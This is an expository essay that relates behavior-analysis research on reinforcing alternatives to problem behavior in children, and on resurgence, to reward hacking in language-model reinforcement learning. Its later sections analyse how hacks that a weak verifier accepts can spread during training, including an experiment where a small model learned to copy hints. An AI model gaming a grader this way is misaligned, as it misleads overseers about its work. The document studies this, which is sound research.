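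Slocum and Vollmer (2015), in *A Comparison of Positive and Negative Reinforcement for Compliance*, saw a possible flaw in Lalli's study. Participants got a new instruction only every 30 seconds, with 10-second pauses between prompts, and these short rests might have made escape less attractive. One participant, Jay, also responded to breaks given for compliance only if he had been through the food condition first.

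Slocum and Vollmer therefore gave instructions to five children aged 4 to 8 with only three seconds between one task and the next. In both conditions, any problem behavior earned a 30-second break. Compliance also earned a 30-second break in one condition, while in the other it earned a bite of food such as potato chips or chocolate, and the next instruction came three seconds later even if the child was still eating. The therapist wore different colored T-shirts so that the children could tell the conditions apart.

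The five children averaged 2.4 instances of problem behavior a minute when compliance earned only praise, 1.3 when it earned a break and 0.5 when it earned food. They complied with 11% of instructions for praise, 23% for breaks and 55% for food. Food reduced problem behavior in all five children, but breaks did so reliably in only two, Nicholas and Stephen. The researchers later gave seven-year-old Ali food for about one in ten instances of compliance instead of every one, and her protests stayed rare.

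Given these results, the rule that an alternative must earn the same reward as the problem behavior is too strict. The children hit to get out of work, but the more successful alternative gave them more work. Braiden, one of the four-year-olds, faced about 25 instructions in a food session and 12 in a break session.

The simplest explanation is that the children liked food better than breaks. Another is that food made the lesson less unpleasant, so they had less to escape from. Slocum and Vollmer support the second explanation with an experiment by Lomas and colleagues (2010), in which food reduced problem behavior even though it came regardless of what the child did. That food can't have worked by making compliance more rewarding. Food might also be powerful because children get snacks less often than breaks. If food makes work more pleasant, a therapist may be able to give some of it without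 requiring compliance, but if it works only because children prefer it to a break, food given that way would be wasted.

The case for a truly different reward is weaker than it looks. Braiden and Ali, who showed the clearest benefit, had already been using problem behavior partly to get food or toys. Nicholas and Stephen were never tested for this. The sessions also lasted only five minutes, which gave the children little time to tire of chocolate.

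A therapist can also add something to the break instead of replacing it. Piazza and colleagues (1997) tried this with three children who used problem behavior both to escape work and to get other things. When compliance brought a break with preferred items and problem behavior brought a plain break, two of the children switched to complying, while the third needed extinction.

Briggs, Dozier and colleagues (2019), in *Further investigation of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior without extinction*, compared a longer break with a better one. Their four participants always got a 30-second break for destructive behavior. A two-minute break for compliance did not get them to comply. A 30-second break with a favorite item was enough for two of them, and the other two needed a break that was both longer and better. By the formula above, a two-minute break is worth only about 1.7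 times as much as a 30-second one, so it is not surprising that length alone did not work.

Briggs and colleagues also reinforced compliance less often, as a school would eventually have to do. Three of the four participants then needed both the longer break and the favorite item to keep destructive behavior low, including at least one for whom the item alone had been enough at first. An advantage large enough to make a child switch at first may therefore be too small once a teacher asks for several tasks per break.

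### Testing which difference a child responds to

Since children differ, it would help to know in advance whether to offer better toys, longer breaks or quicker responses. Testing this by reinforcing aggression under one set of conditions after another, as Athens and Vollmer did, is slow and sometimes dangerous.

Kunnavatana and colleagues had three people choose between two switches. In some choices, one switch gave a favorite item and the other a less-liked one. In others, one gave 15 seconds with an item and the other gave 90. The researchers then tested quality, amount and delay against each other, for example by offering a better item later or a worse one now. All three people responded most to quality and least to amount. Brown reports that two of them at first showed no consistent preference for 90 seconds over 15. Only one of those two came to prefer the longer period when it was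 raised to 180 seconds.

If the test was valid, a treatment based on quality should have worked and one based on amount should have failed. When only the amount favored the request, problem behavior still fell to zero or nearly zero in all three people, but only one of them made more requests than before. All three made more requests when the request brought something better. Problem behavior can evidently decline without requests replacing it, so a therapist who tracked only aggression would have judged both treatments successful.

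MacNaul and colleagues refined the method with Leo and three younger children. They first raised the duration of one option by five seconds per session until the child always chose it, then raised the delay of one option in the same way until the child always chose the immediate one. Maggie always chose the longer option at 15 seconds, Roberto at 20 and Leo at 30, when the other option lasted 5 seconds. Dominick did so at 35 seconds, when the other option lasted 10. The delays needed ranged from 15 seconds for Maggie to 40 for Dominick.

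If small differences on ratio schedules were enough to decide a choice, we would expect smaller thresholds than these. But the difference grew as the child gained experience, so a child who needed six sessions to work out which card was better would get the same score as a child who knew at once but didn't care until the difference was large.

In the next step, the researchers found that quality mattered most to Roberto, Maggie and Leo, and immediacy to Dominick. They then built two treatments for each child, one that favored the request on the dimension most important to that child and one that favored it on the least important. In Dominick's first treatment, he got a toy immediately if he asked and after 40 seconds if he pulled at people's clothes. In his second, he waited 40 seconds either way, but got 35 seconds with the toy for asking and 10 for pulling. Both treatments reduced problem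 behavior and increased requests in all four children.

Some children asked more often under one treatment than the other, but these differences are weak evidence of which was better. Each session ran until the child had earned ten reinforcers, and the researchers divided requests by total time. In Dominick's second treatment, every request took at least 75 seconds of waiting and playing, compared with 10 seconds in his first, so he could not have asked as often however much he liked it. Leo's rates are hard to compare for the same reason. He seemed to do better with the dimension that mattered less to him, but the treatment that was supposed to be stronger put a 35-second wait after every request.

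The fairly elaborate assessment ended in two treatments that both worked, and MacNaul and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been necessary. It also gave the children a lot of practice, since by the time treatment started they had made many rewarded choices and therapists had taught them the request. The children were recruited through flyers, and two-year-old Maggie's problem behavior was screaming. Milder behavior that has worked for less time should be easier to displace than Clark's.

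Brown instead worsened the payoff for the target behavior step by step. At first, six children could get two minutes with their favorite item for either of two responses. The target response was real destructive behavior for two of the children and a stand-in, such as touching a pad, for the other four. Three children changed their choices when the target response brought only their third or fourth favorite item. None of the six did so when it brought 10 seconds instead of 120, and none of the four who reached the delay test did so when the item was delayed. Those delays may have been too short, since Brown based them on how quickly each child normally responded, and the longest could have been as little as eight seconds. Still, three children did not consistently abandon the target response when it brought a worse item or a twelfth of the time.

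In a similar experiment by Randall and colleagues, five college students pressed buttons to earn 30 seconds with a tablet. The tablet went from having their five favorite apps to having no apps and no internet. Only two students showed a clear point at which they became indifferent between the buttons. The other three kept switching. Students who take part for course credit may press the other button just to see what it does.

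Iannaccone and colleagues (2023) also used college students and buttons. They improved the payoff for the alternative without changing the payoff for the response that stood in for problem behavior. Behaviorist Book Club's *Varying reinforcer dimensions during differential reinforcement without extinction*, a summary for practitioners, recommends improving quality first, based on this study. That agrees with most of the work with children, but a laboratory model can't show how large the improvement has to be, because a student has no long history of getting what they want from the wrong button.

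A more basic doubt is that arbitrary responses may not be good stand-ins for clinically relevant behavior. Morlino (2023), in *Comparison of Parameter Hierarchy Assessments with Arbitrary and Clinically Relevant Behavior*, ran the same kind of assessment with both, and the results did not match. Kenneth's 98% preference for praise had raised the same doubt. A switch test can probably reveal that a child doesn't care about a reward at all, but it is a poor guide to whether that reward will displace aggression.

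### Better overall, but not slower

In most of these treatments, the alternative was better on one dimension and equal on the others, so they can't show whether it would still work if it were worse on one. The food studies can, because a child who complied for food did more work and gave up a break that a single hit would have brought. Compliance still rose and problem behavior fell. Neef's students likewise accepted a much lower rate of payment to get nickels. The alternative can therefore be worse on some dimensions, as long as it is better overall for the particular child, and by enough to overcome the bias toward problem behavior that all seven of Athens and Vollmer's children showed when the terms were equal.

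A therapist can't calculate from a chart which behavior has the better payoff overall. No study here measures how much extra waiting a more appealing toy makes up for, and the same conditions that got Lana to switch to requests changed Justin's behavior little. In practice, a therapist can do what Athens and Vollmer did, which was to start with a clear advantage for the request, watch both behaviors, and increase the advantage if the request doesn't take over. They also suggest that the alternative might replace problem behavior even if problem behavior still earns reinforcers more often, provided that the alternative's reinforcers last longer, are better and come sooner, but they didn't test this.

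Delaying the reward is the worst way to make a request less attractive than problem behavior. When choosing between colored lights, Roberto, Maggie and Leo would wait for something they liked better, but Roberto and Leo, like Dominick, showed problem behavior in the sessions where they chose the delayed option. A smaller or duller reward completes the request, but a delayed one leaves the child with nothing for half a minute while hitting is still available. If hitting is also rewarded immediately, the child has most reason to hit during that wait.

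## Why past reinforcement still matters after the alternative wins

By the end of a successful treatment, a child may ask for every break and hardly ever hit. The current conditions can explain that, but what happens when they change also depends on how hitting and asking were reinforced in the past. Mace, McComas and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior Increases Resistance to Extinction*, found that reinforcing an alternative made problem behavior less frequent but harder to eliminate.

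Their first experiment involved three people with developmental disabilities who pulled hair, were aggressive or stole food. The researchers reinforced this behavior in one phase. In another, they added DRA for playing appropriately with toys or asking for food, and problem behavior fell. After each phase, they stopped all reinforcement and blocked any attempts at problem behavior. Podlesnik and DeLeon (2015), in *Behavioral Momentum Theory*, report that the behavior disappeared within ten sessions after the phase without DRA, but took about three times as long to disappear after DRA. The absolute amount of problem behavior during extinction was also higher after DRA, so the lower starting point alone doesn't explain the result.

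### More reinforcement in the same setting

Mace and colleagues expected this because of earlier work with pigeons. In 1990, Nevin and colleagues gave pigeons a right-hand key that earned 15 reinforcers an hour, whether the keys were red or green. When the keys were green, a left-hand key earned another 45. The birds pecked the right key less in green, as the matching law predicts. But when the researchers fed them before the session or stopped the food, pecking on the right key persisted more in green than in red, and about as much as in a third setting where the right key earned all 60 reinforcers by itself.

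Behavioral momentum theory explains this by comparing behavior to a moving object. The rate of a behavior is like velocity, and its persistence is like mass. Reinforcing an alternative lowers the rate of the problem behavior, but every reinforcer that arrives in a setting adds to the mass of all the behavior there, whichever behavior earned it. The simplest version of the theory is

$$\log_{10}\frac{B_x}{B_0}=-\frac{x}{r^{\,b}},$$

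where $B_0$ is the response rate before a disruption, $B_x$ is the rate during it, $x$ is the size of the disruption and $r$ is the total reinforcement rate in the setting. Experiments put $b$ at about 0.5. A disruption that cuts a behavior to 10% of its former rate in a setting with 24 reinforcers an hour would then leave it at 36% in a setting with 120.

If the setting matters this much, teaching the alternative in a different setting should avoid the problem. Mace and colleagues tried this with four rats. In one setting, signaled by a flickering light, a target lever earned 24 food pellets an hour and an alternative lever earned 96. Each lever also had a separate setting, with its own signal, where it earned food at the same rate. The researchers then stopped all food and presented the signals for the two separate settings together. Relative to its earlier rate, pressing on the target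 lever died out faster with these combined signals than in the setting where the rats had learned both responses.

Two children showed the same pattern. Therapists in colored gowns gave them breaks for disruptive behavior up to 48 times an hour and for requests up to 180 times an hour, either in the same setting or in separate ones. During extinction, disruption persisted less if the two behaviors had been reinforced in separate settings.

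Podlesnik and DeLeon raise two doubts about these results. The separately trained target had more exposure to extinction, because the researchers also tested it alone. And combining the signals sometimes worked no better than extinguishing the target alone. Podlesnik answered the first doubt in an experiment with six pigeons, where separate training still helped when he removed the extra exposure. In these birds, the combination also worked better than extinction alone.

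Teaching a request in another room may give only temporary protection if the family can't use extinction and hitting still earns breaks once the child uses the request at home. When the researchers combined the two settings for the same pigeons but kept reinforcing both responses for 21 sessions, the target response became as persistent as if the birds had learned both responses together.

### When the alternative stops paying

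When DRA ended in Mace's first experiment, the alternative and the problem behavior stopped earning reinforcers at the same time. The loss of reinforcement for the alternative can be enough to bring back an old behavior. Behavior analysts call this resurgence, the return of a previously reinforced behavior when conditions get worse for a newer one. For example, a child who has learned to ask for a tablet may start hitting again when the tablet's battery is dead.

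The old behavior can return even when the alternative is still reinforced some of the time. In *Resurgence During Treatment Challenges* (Marsteller and St. Peter, 2012), three students earned points by clicking a black circle and then by clicking a red one instead. When only 70% of red clicks earned points, all three occasionally clicked the black circle again, although it earned nothing. They stopped within 15 minutes. They clicked it more when neither circle earned points. A seven-year-old boy with autism showed a similar pattern with problem behavior.

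A larger cut in reinforcement for the alternative response can do more damage. Marsteller and St. Peter describe a 2009 study in which Volkert and colleagues went straight from reinforcing every request to reinforcing every twelfth one, and problem behavior returned in all three children. The smaller cut may explain why St. Peter Pipkin's omission errors seemed harmless when problem behavior was not reinforced. At worst, those errors still left one alternative response in five reinforced.

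### Resurgence as a choice

A comparison of current payoffs has nothing to say about a child who hits when neither hitting nor asking works, because the ratio is zero to zero. In 2017, Shahan and Craig proposed a way around this, which they called Resurgence as Choice. It keeps the idea of matching but replaces current reinforcement with a weighted record of past reinforcement:

$$\frac{B_{target}}{k}=\frac{V_{target}}{V_{target}+V_{alternative}+1/A}$$

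The target is the old behavior, and $k$ is its highest possible rate. The term $1/A$ works much like background reinforcement in Herrnstein's equation. $A$ measures how strongly the two options together invigorate behavior, and equals a constant $a$ times the sum of their values. As both options lose value, $1/A$ grows and the animal does less of both.

Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, set out how to calculate the values. Each is an average of the reinforcement rates $R_x$ in past sessions, with recent sessions counting more:

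$$V=\sum_x w_xR_x,\qquad w_x=\frac{1/t_x^{\,c}}{\sum_i 1/t_i^{\,c}}$$

Here $t_x$ is 1 for the current session, 2 for the one before it, and so on. The exponent $c$ rises with the average reinforcement rate, but if we hold it at 2 for simplicity, the current session counts four times as much as the previous one and nine times as much as the one before that.

Suppose hitting earned 60 breaks an hour for four sessions. Hitting then stopped working, and asking earned 60 an hour for five sessions. With $a=0.005$, the equation gives the following:

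| Session | Asking earns | $V_{target}$ | $V_{alternative}$ | $1/A$ | Hitting, as a share of its maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of treatment | 60 an hour | 3.0 | 57.0 | 3.3 | 4.7% |
| Sixth, no change | 60 an hour | 2.3 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| Sixth, asking pays less | 15 an hour | 2.3 | 28.7 | 6.5 | 6.0% |
| Sixth, asking stops paying | 0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 9.4 | 7.4% |

By the last row, the value of hitting has dropped by about a quarter since the fifth session. But the value of asking has dropped by two-thirds, so hitting makes up a larger share of their combined value.

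Hitting returns more strongly if it never stopped earning breaks. If it had kept earning 15 an hour during and after treatment, the same calculation would put it at 22% of its maximum in the fifth session and 40% once asking stopped earning breaks. A therapist who relies on requests earning more than hitting, instead of using extinction, therefore has to keep rewarding requests generously. A language model could similarly go back to a reward hack when honest solutions seldom earn reward, though its training needn't keep a record of past rewards as this calculation does.

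### Momentum theory's explanation

Momentum theory also has an equation for resurgence. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives Nevin and Shahan's version for clinicians:

$$\frac{B_t}{B_0}=10^{\,-t(c+dr+pR_a)/(r+R_a)^{0.5}}$$

Here $t$ is the time since problem behavior stopped producing reinforcers, $r$ is the rate at which it used to produce them, and $R_a$ is the rate for the alternative. The constants $c$ and $d$ reflect the effects of extinction ($c$ is not the exponent above), and $p$ reflects how much the alternative suppresses problem behavior. Reinforcement for the alternative suppresses problem behavior through the numerator and adds mass through the denominator. When that reinforcement stops, the suppression ends at once but the added mass remains.

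For example, with $c=1$, $d=0.001$ and $r=60$, problem behavior would return to 9% of its original rate in the eleventh session if the alternative had earned 60 reinforcers an hour, and to 21% if it had earned 240. If treatment had lasted until the thirty-first session, problem behavior would return to 0.1% of its original rate with the alternative at 60 reinforcers an hour. So the theory predicts less resurgence after longer treatment, after less frequent reinforcement of the alternative, and after less frequent reinforcement of the problem behavior before treatment.

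Animal experiments supported the last of these predictions well. Podlesnik and DeLeon collected the available data, mostly from pigeons, on several kinds of relapse, including resurgence. In every data set, the old behavior came back more strongly in the setting that had originally provided more reinforcement.

Mace's main finding doesn't distinguish between the two theories, even though momentum theory inspired it. With the rats' reinforcement rates of 24 and 96 an hour, the table's constants and a long, steady history, Resurgence as Choice also predicts more persistence after DRA. In the third session after all reinforcement stops, it predicts that the target will occur at 14% of its maximum rate if the animal had an alternative, and at 8% if it didn't. According to the theory, the animal with the alternative takes longer to stop responding because it has more total value to lose. Other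 constants would give other figures, but persistence after DRA can be explained without assuming that reinforcers add mass to a setting.

### Tests with children

Nevin, Mace and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Signaled and Unsignaled Alternative Reinforcement on Persistence and Relapse*, tested whether a richer alternative leads to a stronger relapse. Four boys with autism could have requests granted four times as often by one therapist as by another, who wore a different colored shirt. Problem behavior earned nothing from either therapist and fell to low levels with both.

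When requests stopped working, problem behavior came back more strongly with the richer therapist for Jose and Norman. Jeremy showed the same difference in one test and the reverse in the next. George's self-injury barely returned until it got him an iPad again, and then it was generally higher with the richer therapist. These results moderately support momentum theory. The pigeon results in the same study were less consistent with it. After rich baseline reinforcement, six of seven pigeons showed more resurgence where the alternative had been richer, but only two of seven did after lean baseline reinforcement. Resurgence was also greater overall after the lean baseline, contrary to the theory's prediction.

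The largest set of comparisons comes from *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which combined four studies of children with severe destructive behavior. Each child went through baseline, communication training with extinction, and a test in which no response was reinforced. They did this under two sets of conditions, each marked with a different color. One set included a change that should reduce resurgence according to momentum theory. Of the 24 children, three showed little or no resurgence under either set, so the analysis covers 21.

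The theory makes predictions about behavior as a proportion of its baseline rate, but a family will care about the actual number of hits. The results depend heavily on which measure one uses:

| Change that should reduce resurgence | Children with less resurgence, relative to baseline | Median change | Children with less resurgence, actual rate | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem behavior earned less before treatment | 6 of 6 | 67% less | 3 of 6 | 10% less |
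| Requests earned less during treatment | 1 of 3 | 97% more | 1 of 3 | 48% more |
| Three times as many treatment sessions | 4 of 6 | 47% less | 4 of 6 | 37% less |
| All three changes | 6 of 6 | 64% less | 4 of 6 | 32% less |

The first row clearly supports momentum theory only when behavior is measured relative to baseline. Some children hit more during baseline when hitting was reinforced less often, so the same amount of later hitting was a smaller proportion of their baseline rate. Owen, one of these six children, averaged 11 destructive acts a minute in the test after the lean baseline and 9.8 after the rich one, even though the lean condition produced the lower rate as a proportion of baseline.

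The second row goes against the theory, though it represents only three children. Reinforcing requests less often did not reliably protect against resurgence. Shahan and colleagues point out that in laboratory studies, reinforcing the alternative less often tends to produce a smaller rebound only because it had suppressed the old behavior less. Resurgence as Choice predicts the same pattern. If asking had earned 15 breaks an hour throughout treatment in the earlier example, hitting would have fallen from 10.3% of its maximum at the end of treatment to 6.4% when asking stopped earning breaks. There would have been no rebound, but the child would have hit more than twice as much during treatment as in the earlier example.

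The third row suggests a stronger effect of treatment length than the wider evidence supports. Mitteer and colleagues cite a follow-up study that found no consistent effect across a much wider range of durations, and another group's review of 40 cases that found only a weak, nonsignificant correlation. These findings are also a problem for Resurgence as Choice. By the table's calculation, extending treatment from five sessions to 15 would reduce the return of hitting from 7.4% to 1.4%. The full theory predicts a smaller reduction, because $c$ falls as hitting's average rate of reinforcement falls, so old sessions keep more of their weight. In rats, longer treatment does reduce resurgence, but by too little to suggest much benefit in a clinic.

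Mitteer and colleagues conclude that momentum theory is an "imperfect framework" and recommend looking at alternatives such as Resurgence as Choice. That seems fair, but their experiments test only momentum theory's predictions, so any failure of those predictions is only weak evidence for Resurgence as Choice.

Most of these studies used extinction during treatment. Brown, Greer and colleagues (2020) compared treatment with and without it in *Resurgence following differential reinforcement of alternative behavior implemented with and without extinction*. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, the target behavior occurred more often during treatment without extinction, but resurgence afterwards was about the same.

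Teaching several requests instead of one doesn't seem to prevent the old behavior from returning either. In *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*, Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues (2025) taught either one request or several to eight people with challenging behavior. Resurgence occurred in both groups, with no consistent difference in severity, but those who knew several requests kept asking for longer. Houck's advice to teach more than one request may therefore help people keep communicating when their requests go unrewarded, even if it doesn't stop the hitting.

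### What an unanswered request means

A record of past reinforcement may still omit what the person or animal learned when the alternative earned nothing. Shahan and colleagues studied this with 49 rats. For 25 sessions, pressing a target lever earned food every 10 seconds on average. The target lever then earned nothing for 13 sessions, while an alternative lever earned food at the same rate. For one group, the alternative worked in every session. For the others, it worked only in every second session. The sessions in between, when neither lever worked, lasted 5, 15 or 30 minutes or lengthened from 5 to 30 minutes.

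When the researchers then stopped all food, the rats whose alternative had always worked went back to the target lever, as did those that had experienced only 5-minute sessions without food. The 15-minute sessions reduced resurgence, and neither the 30-minute group nor the group with lengthening sessions showed a significant increase. Reducing resurgence didn't require more target presses during treatment, since the total was about the same in all the groups.

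The researchers' explanation is that the rats had learned that when the alternative lever stops working, the target lever doesn't work either. The 2017 equation has no place for such a lesson, so a revised version adds two multipliers:

$$\frac{B_{target}}{k}=\frac{V_{target}}{V_{target}+d_1V_{alternative}+d_0/A}$$

The first, $d_1$, favors the alternative, because food from that lever signals that the target isn't producing any. The second, $d_0$, favors doing nothing, because the absence of food signals that neither lever is producing it. In the last row of the earlier table, setting $d_0$ to 5 and leaving $d_1$ at 1 would cut hitting from 7.4% of its maximum to 3.3%.

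The revised equation accounted for 94% of the variation in the rats' behavior, using five parameters fitted to 205 data points. It describes the data well, but this is less impressive than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers fitted the strength of the learned signals to the same behavior they were explaining. The equation also underestimated how much the rats with 5-minute sessions returned to the target during those sessions.

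The equivalent lesson for a child would be that when asking doesn't bring a break, hitting won't either. Adults can teach this only if hitting no longer earns a break. If it still does, the child may instead learn to hit when a request goes unanswered.

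## How training divides a model's behavior between two paid strategies

Psychologists have to infer the rule an animal uses to choose by watching its behavior, but a language model is trained with a known formula, so researchers can calculate what should happen when an honest attempt and a reward hack both earn reward.

Let $\pi_A$ be the probability that the model makes an honest attempt at a problem and $\pi_H$ the probability that it hacks, and suppose it always does one or the other. Honest attempts get an average reward of $r_A$, and hacks get $r_H$. If the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $r_A$ is the solve rate, so it is 0.2 when one honest attempt in five passes. If the hack always passes, $r_H$ is 1.

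### The better-paid strategy takes over

In the simplest model, each strategy has an adjustable score $z$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_H=\frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H}+e^{z_A}}$$

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that most language-model reinforcement learning belongs to, moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward, $J=\pi_H r_H+\pi_A r_A$. For the hack's score, the slope is

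$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_H}=\pi_H\,(r_H-J)=\pi_H\pi_A\,(r_H-r_A).$$

The middle expression is how often the model hacks, multiplied by how far a hack beats the average. The slope for the honest score has the same size and the opposite sign. Since the log-odds of hacking are just $z_H-z_A$, they change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_A}=2\,\pi_H\pi_A\,(r_H-r_A),$$

with the learning rate set to 1. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for any number of outcomes.

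As long as the hack earns more reward, the right-hand side stays positive and the odds of hacking keep rising, rather than settling at a level that reflects the two rewards. Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons behaved similarly on two ratio schedules, eventually pecking almost exclusively at one key.

How fast this happens depends heavily on how common the hack already is. With a solve rate of 20% and a hack that the model uses 1% of the time, the log-odds of the hack rise at $2\times0.01\times0.99\times0.8$, or about 0.016 per unit of training time. At an even split they rise 25 times as fast. Solving the equation shows that going from 1% to 10% takes about 88% of the time needed to go from 1% to 50%. A hack that starts at 0.1% takes more than nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%.

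The hack rate could therefore be close to zero early in training even if the hack later becomes the dominant behavior. The slow start also gives honest attempts time to improve. If the solve rate climbs from 20% to 90% while the hack is still rare, the gap in average reward shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 and the hack grows an eighth as fast.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same slow start in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This widely used method draws a group of outputs for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division matters most on very hard problems. If honest attempts never pass and the hack makes up 1% of a large group, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it strengthens the push toward the hack tenfold. At a solve rate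 of 20%, the division makes the push only about two and a half times as strong.

### Do models have strategies?

A real model has millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every output depends on most of them, so no separate parameter controls hacking. The two-score model is useful only if training tends to raise or lower whole families of outputs together.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of outputs that respond alike to training updates. They took correct solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and calculated how an update that favored one solution would affect another. The update would generally favor solutions that used the same method, and would have little effect on solutions that used different methods or make them less likely. So a strategy in this sense roughly corresponds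 to what a person would call a method, at least for mathematics.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions using two strategies, "Alice" and "Bob", each about half the time. Alice correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

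The model stopped using the strategy that answered B because that strategy earned no reward on A. It still had the knowledge it needed for B, since the questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers had built in the clear division between Alice and Bob, so this is good evidence that training can select between whole strategies, but weaker evidence that real hacks and honest attempts separate as clearly.

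Sinha and colleagues show that a different training rule would make a model divide its outputs among strategies. The rule divides each reward by how common its outcome currently is, which cancels the advantage of being common, so the outcomes settle at shares proportional to their rewards. Herrnstein's hypothetical animal similarly divides its responses 80 to 20 because the chances of reinforcement are 0.4 and 0.1. The rule helps a developer who wants many different good answers, but it doesn't fix reward hacking. If a hack received a reward of 1 and honest attempts received 0.2, the hack would still make up 83% of the outputs.

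### When hacks and correct answers pay the same

So far, the honest strategy has included failed attempts. One can also sort outputs by result into correct answers ($G$), hacks that the grader accepts ($H$) and outputs that it rejects. Correct answers and accepted hacks now earn the same reward, 1, and the average reward $J$ is the share of outputs that the grader accepts.

If each of the three groups has its own score, training raises the score for hacks at $\pi_H(1-J)$ and the score for correct answers at $\pi_G(1-J)$. Every accepted output beats the average by the same amount, $1-J$, but the more common kind comes up more often and so gets more of these increases. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer change at

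$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_G}=(1-J)(\pi_H-\pi_G).$$

Suppose the model starts with 10% correct answers, 5% hacks and 85% rejected outputs. By the time the grader accepts 90% of outputs, correct answers outnumber hacks by about 7 to 1, and at 99% by about 21 to 1. If the starting shares of correct answers and hacks are swapped, hacks outnumber correct answers by the same ratios. A training curve of average reward would look the same in both cases.

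Sinha et al. say that equally rewarded outcomes can't stay balanced, but this is true only while the model also produces failures, which the leading strategy can displace as it grows. If the model produced only hacks and correct answers, $J$ would be 1 and the split between them wouldn't change. Rad et al. and Barzdukas et al. also conclude from their own models that, among the strategies with the highest reward, the one that starts ahead gains on the others.

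The advantage a strategy gets from being common also depends on how a model's parameters produce its probabilities. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, and in the standard equation for natural selection, the log-odds between two strategies change at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. Two strategies with equal payoffs would then keep their starting ratio, and a rare strategy would have no slow start on the log scale. A strategy with a higher payoff would still take over, so that prediction is more secure than the one about ties.

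In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that wrong programs that weak tests accepted did not become a larger share of outputs over 400 steps of GRPO, which is a reason for caution about ties in reward. Those programs mostly looked like honest attempts with bugs, so training may have had no separate strategy to strengthen.

### Hack bias and leakage

A model uses the same parameters to produce different answers, so an update that makes correct answers more likely may also make hacks more likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when hacks become more likely relative to correct answers in this more realistic case. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the verifier is the automatic grader.

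For each group of outputs, let $s$ be the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Let $q$ be the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, and let $N$ stand for the rejected outputs. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_G}=J(1-J)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

Hacks gain on correct answers whenever the bracket is positive.

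Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the direction that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. Suppose the failed programs mostly print their results in the wrong format. Updates then teach the model to match the format the tests expect, and a program that simply prints the expected results may benefit even more than a correct one. If the direction instead favors correct answers over hacks, leakage is negative and limits hacking.

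The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so a larger share can lead to updates that increase it further. This isn't inevitable, because the directions also shift as the model changes.

In the special case of the three-score model, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so hacks gain once they make up more than half of the accepted outputs. With shared parameters, the threshold can be anywhere or may not exist.

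In a small artificial choice task with no language in it, Moya and colleagues arranged for leakage to start at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, which puts the threshold at a hack share of 25%. They tried three starting shares:

- At 10%, reward and correctness both rose.
- At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, while reward kept rising.
- At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

They also kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the rejected outputs. With one set of rejected outputs, correctness soon began to fall, but with another it rose throughout the run. Whether a hack spreads during training can therefore depend on what the model's failures look like, so comparing only the hack and the honest solution is not enough to predict the outcome.

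As the middle case also shows, hacks can become a larger share of accepted outputs while correct answers become more common too. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% and the hack share rises from 20% to 40%, correct answers go from 40% to 48% of all outputs. If acceptance then rises to 90% and the hack share to 60%, correct answers drop to 36%. Moya and colleagues use the term reward hacking only when reward rises and correctness falls, as in the second change.

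They tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits according to a table and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and at least one of the first ten wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

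This result fits the prediction for equal rewards, because hacks were more common than correct answers at the start, at 39% of outputs. A second starting model gave the same result, but hacks were more common at the start there too, so the experiment doesn't show whether correct answers would have taken over if they had been more common at the start. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the strategy with the higher average reward took over. A model that copies the hint passes every time, while a model that works through the table can get the last pair wrong and get no reward.

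Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier is fixed and accepts every correct answer, and that training is smooth and follows the exact gradient. Their second derivation assumes that hacks and correct answers earn equal reward. A verifier that sometimes rejected correct work would break that assumption and give hacks a further advantage. The growth condition describes only the current moment of training, so a hack share that is rising now may not keep rising.

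Moya and colleagues also show that if the verifier rewards two outputs equally, the training record is the same whichever one is correct, so no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. Checking some accepted outputs by other means can show which are correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of accepted outputs in the digit task and used the results to correct the updates, the model finished with 95.2% correct answers. In effect, the audits made the reward for a hack smaller than the reward for an honest solution, just as a therapist who can tell a bite from the use of a picture card can reward the bite less.

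### A penalty for leaving the starting model

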